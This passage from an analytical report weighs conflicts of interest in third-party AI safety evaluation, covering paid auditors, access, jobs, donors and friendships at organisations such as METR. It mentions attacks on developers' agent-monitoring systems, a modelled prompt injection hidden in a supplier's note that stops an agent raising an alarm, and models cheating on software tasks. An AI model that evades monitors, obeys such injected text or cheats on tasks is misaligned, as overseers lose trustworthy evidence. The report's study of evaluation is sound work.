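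The pattern doesn't hold everywhere in medicine. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven earlier studies of surgical research. Five found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the reverse in animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol. Favourable results were reported by 47 percent of industry-sponsored studies and 72 percent of the others, although the numbers were small enough for this difference to be chance.

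If the statin difference is real, one plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants to know the truth. A developer that hires an evaluator as a consultant has a similar reason to want the truth.

Drug manufacturers often run their own trials or have employees among the authors, so many sponsored trials resemble a developer's internal tests more than an outside evaluation. The medical figures therefore probably overstate how much a fee alone would change what an independent evaluator reports.

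### Audit fees and reputation

The best evidence in favor of paid evaluation comes from company auditors. An auditor who doubts that a client will survive the coming year is supposed to say so in a "going-concern" opinion. Clients dislike these opinions because they can frighten lenders and investors. If higher fees make auditors more lenient, auditors should issue fewer of these opinions to clients that pay them more.

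In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no evidence that auditors who earned large fees for other services, such as consulting, were less likely to issue a going-concern opinion. They found no effect from audit fees or total fees either. The results held when they changed the method in several ways. The usual explanation is that auditors stand to lose more from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by keeping one client happy.

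Later research on audit fees is mixed. Studies of what auditors report tend to find that fees have little effect, but studies of investors tend to find that they think less of an audit when the auditor sells the client a lot of other services. Some evidence also suggests that small audit firms yield to client pressure more easily than large ones, which is a concern for AI evaluation because most evaluators are small.

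Every company in these studies pays its auditor, so the researchers can compare large fees with small ones but not payment with no payment. If being paid at all made auditors a little more lenient, whatever the size of the fee, the researchers would miss it. A going-concern opinion is also an unusual kind of judgment, because everyone soon finds out whether the company went bankrupt, and an auditor who gave no warning would have to justify that decision.

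Whether reputation restrains an AI evaluator depends on how likely someone is to discover that it softened a report. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator could avoid its expected loss of $0.9 million by softening its conclusions. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, discovery would have to cost it more than $9 million to deter it. That is less than two years of its income, and an evaluator caught softening a report might never work again, so the threat could well be enough. If the chance is only 2 percent, discovery would have to cost it more than $45 million, which is more than a small organisation has to lose.

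Discovery is likeliest for tests of released models, which outsiders can repeat, so reputation works best where readers need it least.

An evaluator's incentives also depend on whose good opinion it needs. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency brought auditors customers, because the plants hired the auditors. METR depends on donors who say they want independent work, so a soft report could lose it funding. Evaluators that sell to developers have to please both the developers and the public. Developers presumably also want an evaluator the public believes, so even a cynical developer has some reason to avoid one that is obviously lenient.

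### Bias without intent

Arguments about reputation assume that evaluators know when they are being lenient. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments testing whether people can set aside their loyalties when they have a reason to.

In one experiment, 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm judged five difficult cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company under review had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. The cases were hypothetical and nobody stood to gain anything. The auditors also had unusual reasons for caution, since they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form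 titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, when the same auditors worked out the right figures themselves, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

The other two experiments used members of the public. In each, people acted as buyers and sellers of an invented company, and each had an agent who gave advice on the company's value. The agents then wrote a private estimate that only the experimenters would see, and earned a bonus if it came close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million.

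| Agent's client | Average private estimate, second experiment | Average private estimate, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Seller | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |

Agents couldn't set aside their client's point of view even when they would have earned more by doing so. They knew that their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, but their estimates were $2.9 million above the experts'.

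The second experiment also varied how agents were paid. Some received a fixed $9, some a share of their client's result, and some a small payment plus whatever future business the client chose to give them. The kind of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates, so a fixed fee didn't remove the bias. The kind of payment did affect what agents told their clients. Only 17 percent of those hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation as it stood, compared with 50 percent of those on a fixed fee. Over half of those hoping for future business suggested moving the price further in the client's favour, compared with a little over a quarter of those on a fixed fee.

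This experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing a fixed fee against the hope of renewal, but there are good reasons not to rely on it. It divided only 56 agents among three kinds of payment, so it could have missed a moderate effect on their private estimates. More importantly, the agents began as advocates whose job was to favour the client, whereas nobody asks an AI evaluator to argue that a model is safe before testing it. An evaluator that has advised the developer on its safeguards is closer to the agents' position.

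Moore and colleagues found that agents were biased even on a fixed fee, which defenders of non-contingent fees have to explain. The results also suggest that an unpaid evaluator who comes to see things from the developer's side might be biased, so critics of fees have to accept that removing payment may not be enough. The third experiment tested whether closeness increased the bias by having some agents chat with their clients for a few minutes while others never met them. It found no significant difference, but a few minutes of conversation is far less contact than months in a developer's office.

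### What a lenient test costs the reader

A favourable report from a less thorough evaluator should raise a reader's confidence less, as the earlier example with one dangerous model in five showed. The difference is larger for a reader who starts with even odds that a model is safe. Suppose a good evaluator passes 90 percent of safe models and 10 percent of unsafe ones. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, 90 safe and 10 unsafe ones pass, so a pass raises the reader's confidence from 50 to 90 percent.

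If the evaluator becomes more lenient and passes 40 percent of the unsafe models, 40 unsafe models pass for every 90 safe ones, and a pass raises the reader's confidence that a model is safe to only 69 percent.

| Share of unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model is safe after it passes | Chance that a model is safe after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 25% | 78% | 12% |
| 40% | 69% | 14% |

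When a lenient evaluator fails a model, the result is almost as informative as a failure reported by an evaluator who is not lenient. This is a reason not to dismiss a damaging report merely because a developer paid for it.

The middle row also describes a reader who thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be strict or lenient. This reader can be 78 percent confident in a pass, even if the evaluator is strict. Readers' doubts therefore make honest evaluators' passes less credible, which gives those evaluators a selfish reason to want rules that lenient evaluators would find hard to meet.

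Hiring more evaluators increases a reader's confidence, but slowly. Three passes from lenient evaluators give as much confidence as one pass from a strict evaluator, provided the lenient evaluators make independent mistakes. Further passes add very little if the evaluators all miss the same problems.

The figures from Gujarat suggest that such numbers are plausible. Under the old system, about 56 percent of readings met the standard, but auditors reported that about 84 percent did. If auditors never failed a reading that deserved to pass, they passed roughly 65 percent of violations, and a reading they passed had only a 66 percent chance of meeting the standard, compared with 56 percent for all readings. Under the new system, auditors passed about 14 percent of violations, and about 92 percent of the readings they passed met the standard.

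### AI evaluators themselves

No known study compares what paid and unpaid evaluators report about AI models. Several recent papers address related questions.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for displaying test scores from different organisations side by side. Its page for GPT-5 shows how far the developer's own scores diverge from outsiders' scores on each test, but does not compare paid outsiders with unpaid ones. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry-funded research is cited more and draws on a narrower range of work. This finding bears on influence over the field but does not show whether the results favour the funder.

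*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers research on language technology, but it draws on medicine and nutrition to show why conflicts matter. It cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were seven times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion as studies with no industry money. There is no comparable figure for AI.

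In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used AI models to simulate developers, regulators and funders reacting to test scores. They note that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when developers pay them, but they used the simulation to study whether test questions should be public or secret. They describe it as a way to generate hypotheses. Even a simulation of paid evaluators could show only what follows from its assumptions about how they behave.

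Secrecy is one reason for the gap in evidence. Contract terms were private, so Adan and colleagues had to judge evaluators' independence from what they could observe. A researcher who doesn't know which evaluators a developer paid can't separate the paid reports from the unpaid ones. Evaluators also tend to do different work. METR and Apollo Research are both working inside OpenAI, but on different questions, so a difference in tone between their reports wouldn't show whether payment had influenced them.

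Evidence from other fields makes it likely that payment affects AI evaluation, especially where the developer picks the evaluator, the judgment involves a lot of discretion and outsiders can't repeat the work. But it gives no reliable estimate of how large the effect is. S&P's ratings moved by a fifth of a category, while auditors in Gujarat passed most of the violations they should have caught. An AI evaluator's bias could fall anywhere between the two, or there could be none if the evaluator cares enough about its reputation.

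Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by copying Oostrom's method: collecting several evaluators' tests of the same released model, recording who paid for each, and checking whether evaluators paid by the developer reported lower risks. Including unpublished reports would show whether any difference came from the testing or from the choice of what to publish. A better study would copy the Gujarat experiment, with a neutral body randomly assigning evaluators and forms of payment, and a second team repeating some of the tests. Both studies would need developers to disclose whom they paid and how much, and the second would also need them to accept evaluators they hadn't chosen.

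## Access, jobs, donors and friendships as secondary interests

The studies of paid assessors provide little evidence about evaluators that take no fee, such as METR. An unpaid evaluator may still want access to the developer's next model, its staff may want jobs at the developer or have friends there, and its donors may own shares in the developer. The objective-risk test covers these interests in principle, since anything that could sway the evaluator's judgment counts as a secondary interest. But most conflict rules and nearly all the evidence concern money, and it is much harder to decide how much weight to give a friendship than a fee.

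### Future access

An evaluator of unreleased models needs the developer to invite it back. After the Hugging Face attack, METR's investigators disclosed that the need for good relationships with companies had affected some of their judgment calls. Under the objective-risk test, this need would have counted as a conflict of interest even if they had not disclosed its effect.

Supporters of giving outside researchers deep access point out that these researchers get no salary or shares from the developer. Those are probably an employee's two largest incentives, so removing them helps a lot. But someone who has spent months working with unreleased models will probably want to do so again, especially if their research has come to depend on it. People disagree about how much of the conflict of interest remains, and neither side has data.

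The answer probably varies between organisations. When Buck, of Redwood Research, discussed third-party risk assessment on the forum LessWrong, a reader compared assessors' position to Arthur Andersen's, which the reader said stayed quiet because Enron was too big a client to lose. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning, but said that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers and that losing them would be "by no means an existential threat".

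METR is more exposed, because assessing developers from the inside is a large part of its work. Suppose that losing access to one developer would cost METR a tenth of the roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in six months. If a harsh report made that loss 10 percentage points more likely, the expected cost would be 0.1 × $7.1 million, or $710,000, which is more than the $600,000 the invented evaluator expected to lose in fees. Only the $71 million is a real figure, but the example shows that an unpaid evaluator's interest in access could be as large as a paid evaluator's interest in contract renewal.

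So far, though, METR doesn't seem to have lost much access because of harsh findings. In March 2026 it reported several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, which a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking. In May it criticised some of the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. It then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Anthropic gave METR more access in October. OpenAI announced its agreement with METR in November, less than a month after METR published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had found.

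If developers reliably respond to criticism this way, an evaluator can expect to lose almost nothing by publishing a harsh report. But if a developer quietly stopped inviting an evaluator, there would be little public trace of it, so the public record consists mostly of relationships that survived.

An evaluator can also penalize developers that refuse access. Buck asks whether assessors should give bad scores to developers that don't let them see enough, or make their best guess. Guessing lets a developer benefit from hiding bad news, while a bad score avoids that but is easier to dismiss. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible. Even so, an evaluator might worry less about losing access if it had already announced that it would score refusals harshly.

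### Jobs

METR once disclosed that a member of a team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The medical committee considers a personal stake like this more worrying than money that goes to an institution, and a job can matter more to the person than any fee. Suppose an assessor earns $300,000 and hopes for a $900,000 job at the developer. If a harsh report would cut the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, writing one would cost the assessor an expected $60,000 in the first year. By comparison, the invented evaluator's $600,000 loss is equivalent to $30,000 for each of its 20 staff.

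One person's interest also has more influence in a small team. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny. On a team that size, someone hoping to join the company would probably do a large share of the interviewing and have a say in every conclusion.

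The prospect of a job may not make an assessor lenient. A developer that wants good staff may be more impressed by someone who finds a serious flaw than by someone who misses it. But the assessor can't be sure of that, and the manager who makes the offer may be responsible for the work under review.

People also move from developers to evaluators. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, then ran the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, and is now chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight. A former employer has less to offer than a prospective one, so the interest is usually weaker. It would be stronger if the person still owned shares, which Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding equity would prevent if it covers individual staff. Recusing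 the person from work on their former employer for a year or two would largely address any remaining loyalty, but the evaluator would lose their knowledge where it is most useful.

### Donors and investors

The complaint about METR's donors concerns an indirect link to Anthropic. By Gyges's account, METR's most recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, an American research organisation. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges adds that Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the RAND money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

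The objective-risk test doesn't require proof of such an understanding, but the size and distance of the interest still matter. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it is about 14 percent of the total, just under the 15 percent at which the international accountants' code starts to impose extra requirements on audit firms. An instruction from the investors would also have to pass through two organisations to reach METR. But METR wouldn't need an instruction if it knew who the investors were and could guess what they wanted.

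It's not obvious what the donors would want, because they may also be investors, hoping for reassurance about their investment but also hoping, as donors, to hear about dangers. They also have no financial reason to want a gentle report on OpenAI.

A developer that owns part of an evaluator would gain if that evaluator wrote a harsh report on a competitor, so a rule that covered only leniency would miss the conflict. Anthropic's equity criterion concerns evaluators that own shares in the developer, so a developer's shares in an evaluator would have to count as financial dependence.

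METR bans donations from employees of frontier companies, which removes the most direct link between a developer and METR's budget. Investors in those companies who work elsewhere could still donate, so METR would have to ask its larger donors about their shareholdings to know how much of its funding comes from people with a stake in the developers.

### Friends and spouses

In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also wrote that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff from AI labs. Gyges appreciates the candour but thinks the passage understates the problem, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

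The best-documented tie is the marriage, reported by Curi, between one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack and Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR responded that Christiano joined after the investigation had concluded. That is a good answer for the finished investigation, but a complete disclosure would also include the date when discussions about the seat began, since a prospective position can create an interest too. The timing doesn't remove the conflict for later assessments of OpenAI, but METR can avoid it by keeping the investigator off them.

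Ordinary friendships are harder to write rules for than marriages or business partnerships, because it is hard to define when a colleague is too close. Friendship also doesn't always help the developer, since an employee may tell an evaluator who is a friend about a safety problem that they wouldn't mention to a stranger.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This seems like a good idea because METR's staff currently judge their own conflicts. The firm would need to ask about shared houses and offices as well as shareholdings.

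### Control over publication

Critics who say that an evaluator isn't independent may mean that it wants something from the developer, that the developer can stop it from publishing, or that the two are likely to overlook the same faults. Only the first is a conflict of interest, and the other problems need different remedies.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of control over publication. METR disclosed at the top of the post that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. In a footnote, METR explained that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential material, not approving conclusions about risk. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation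 as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

OpenAI would have had that right even over evaluators who were complete strangers with no wish to please it, so the remedy is a better contract rather than recusal. But control can create an interest if the evaluator softens a draft in advance to get it approved. That seems more likely when a communications team reads the draft, since such a team presumably protects the company's reputation as well as its secrets.

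The distinction matters for METR's reports on Anthropic. Anthropic left the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues intact but redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment. METR's donors, friendships and need for access can hardly have changed much in two weeks, so a change in its conflicts of interest doesn't explain why readers saw so much less of the evidence in November.

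### Shared blind spots

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) separates these problems more formally by grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three scales. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

| Scale | What it measures | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who controls the auditor | The system or its operators review themselves | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access |
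| Substrate | Whether the auditor shares AI models or tools with the system | Same model, tools and hosting | No shared AI components |
| Evidence | Whether anyone could have altered the records unnoticed | The system's own account | Records that even the provider couldn't have fabricated |

Conflicts of interest belong on the principal scale. An outside firm that the audited company hires and pays gets a 2. METR is harder to place because donors fund it but the developer invites it. Although it refuses the developer's fee, it doesn't get a 3, the top grade, because it lacks the enforceable access that grade requires.

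The substrate scale measures shared blind spots. Suppose a system and the AI model that audits it each miss 10 percent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 percent. More generally, if each misses a share p of faults and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). A correlation of 0.5 raises that share from 1 percent to 5.5 percent.

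Adding auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. If every pair of auditors has correlation ρ, a group of n is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, that is less than two for a group of any size. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was equivalent to roughly two independent judges.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also controlled the reviewer, so the review would get a low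 grade on the principal scale too. But an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic could have had the same blind spots if it had relied on the same model. METR took a similar risk at OpenAI when it used a model from the same family as one of the attackers to analyse the attackers' transcripts.

People can share blind spots too. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. This tie gives neither organisation a reason to please a developer, but if evaluators recruit from the same circles and think alike, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ghanem and Al-Bander's substrate scale wouldn't detect this kind of overlap, because it counts only shared AI components.

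The evidence scale covers tampering, not suppression. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond the state of the art partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Such scores would get a low grade because METR couldn't rule out that someone had altered them. Redaction affects evidence that the evaluator has seen but cannot pass on, and none of the three scales measures that directly. Ghanem and Al-Bander do require important records to state what they exclude, much as METR's November table showed what was missing.

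They also built a mathematical model of how much each scale matters. In one type of fault, an instruction hidden in a supplier's note stops an AI agent from raising an alarm. A paid outside auditor that uses the agent's own model family finds and reports 8.9 percent of the faults that the agent missed. The paid auditor reaches 77.3 percent with different technology and better records, and an auditor appointed by a regulator reaches 85.9 percent.

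Payment appears to matter far less than shared technology in this model, but that result assumes a paid auditor reports 90 percent of what it finds. Gujarat's pollution auditors reported only about 35 percent of violations when factories hired them. Using that figure in the model cuts the paid auditor's 77.3 percent to about 30 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander say they chose the model's inputs rather than measuring them, so it cannot settle how much payment matters.

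### Whether the test catches everyone

If access, jobs, donors and friendships all count as secondary interests, probably everyone able to evaluate a frontier model has a conflict of interest, so the test would not help a reader decide whom to trust. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

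This is a fair objection to using the medical committee's low threshold alone. The lawyers' "significant risk" would exclude many casual friendships. The committee itself relies on its severity factors to separate serious conflicts from trivial ones, and they give a plausible ranking of the cases here, from most to least severe:

| Secondary interest | Value to the evaluator | Scope of the relationship |
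|---|---|---|
| Spouse on the board of the developer's foundation, during a later assessment | Very high | Close and lasting |
| Job talks during an assessment | High and personal | Close, but ends if the talks fail |
| Hope of future access | High for an organisation that needs it | Recurs with every assessment |
| Donors with shares in the developer, through intermediaries | Depends on their share of funding | Distant |
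| Friends or a shared office | Nobody can price it | Anything from acquaintance to housemate |

The last row is the least certain, since a close friendship could matter more than a remote donor and perhaps more than a job.

An assessor's discretion can make any of these interests more serious. METR estimated how long a software task, measured in human working time, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. Its usual method counts cheating as failure and gave about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours. METR published all three estimates and considered none robust. An assessor hoping for a job with the developer could have changed the result more than twentyfold by choosing which estimate to report, without inventing any data. The prospect of a job would matter much less if the assessor were running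 a fixed test with prescribed scoring.

The factors for harm depend on the model and the report. They are the same whether an assessor hopes for a job or shares an office, so they don't help with this ranking, but they are useful for deciding which evaluations need the strictest rules. A close friendship should be less acceptable in a review of catastrophic risks with mostly redacted evidence than in a test that anyone can repeat on a public model.

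They also do not help a reader choose between embedded evaluators on the basis of access, since all of them depend on the developer for it. The exception is an organisation like Redwood, which could continue without official relationships. The objection is therefore strongest for access, because excluding everyone with that interest could leave nobody to do the work.

Conflicts that arise from spouses and job talks are much easier to avoid, because they affect particular people and an evaluator can give the assessment to somebody else. METR has about 35 employees, according to the figure Gyges cites, so it should usually be able to find a replacement, though it may have only one or two candidates for the most specialised work.
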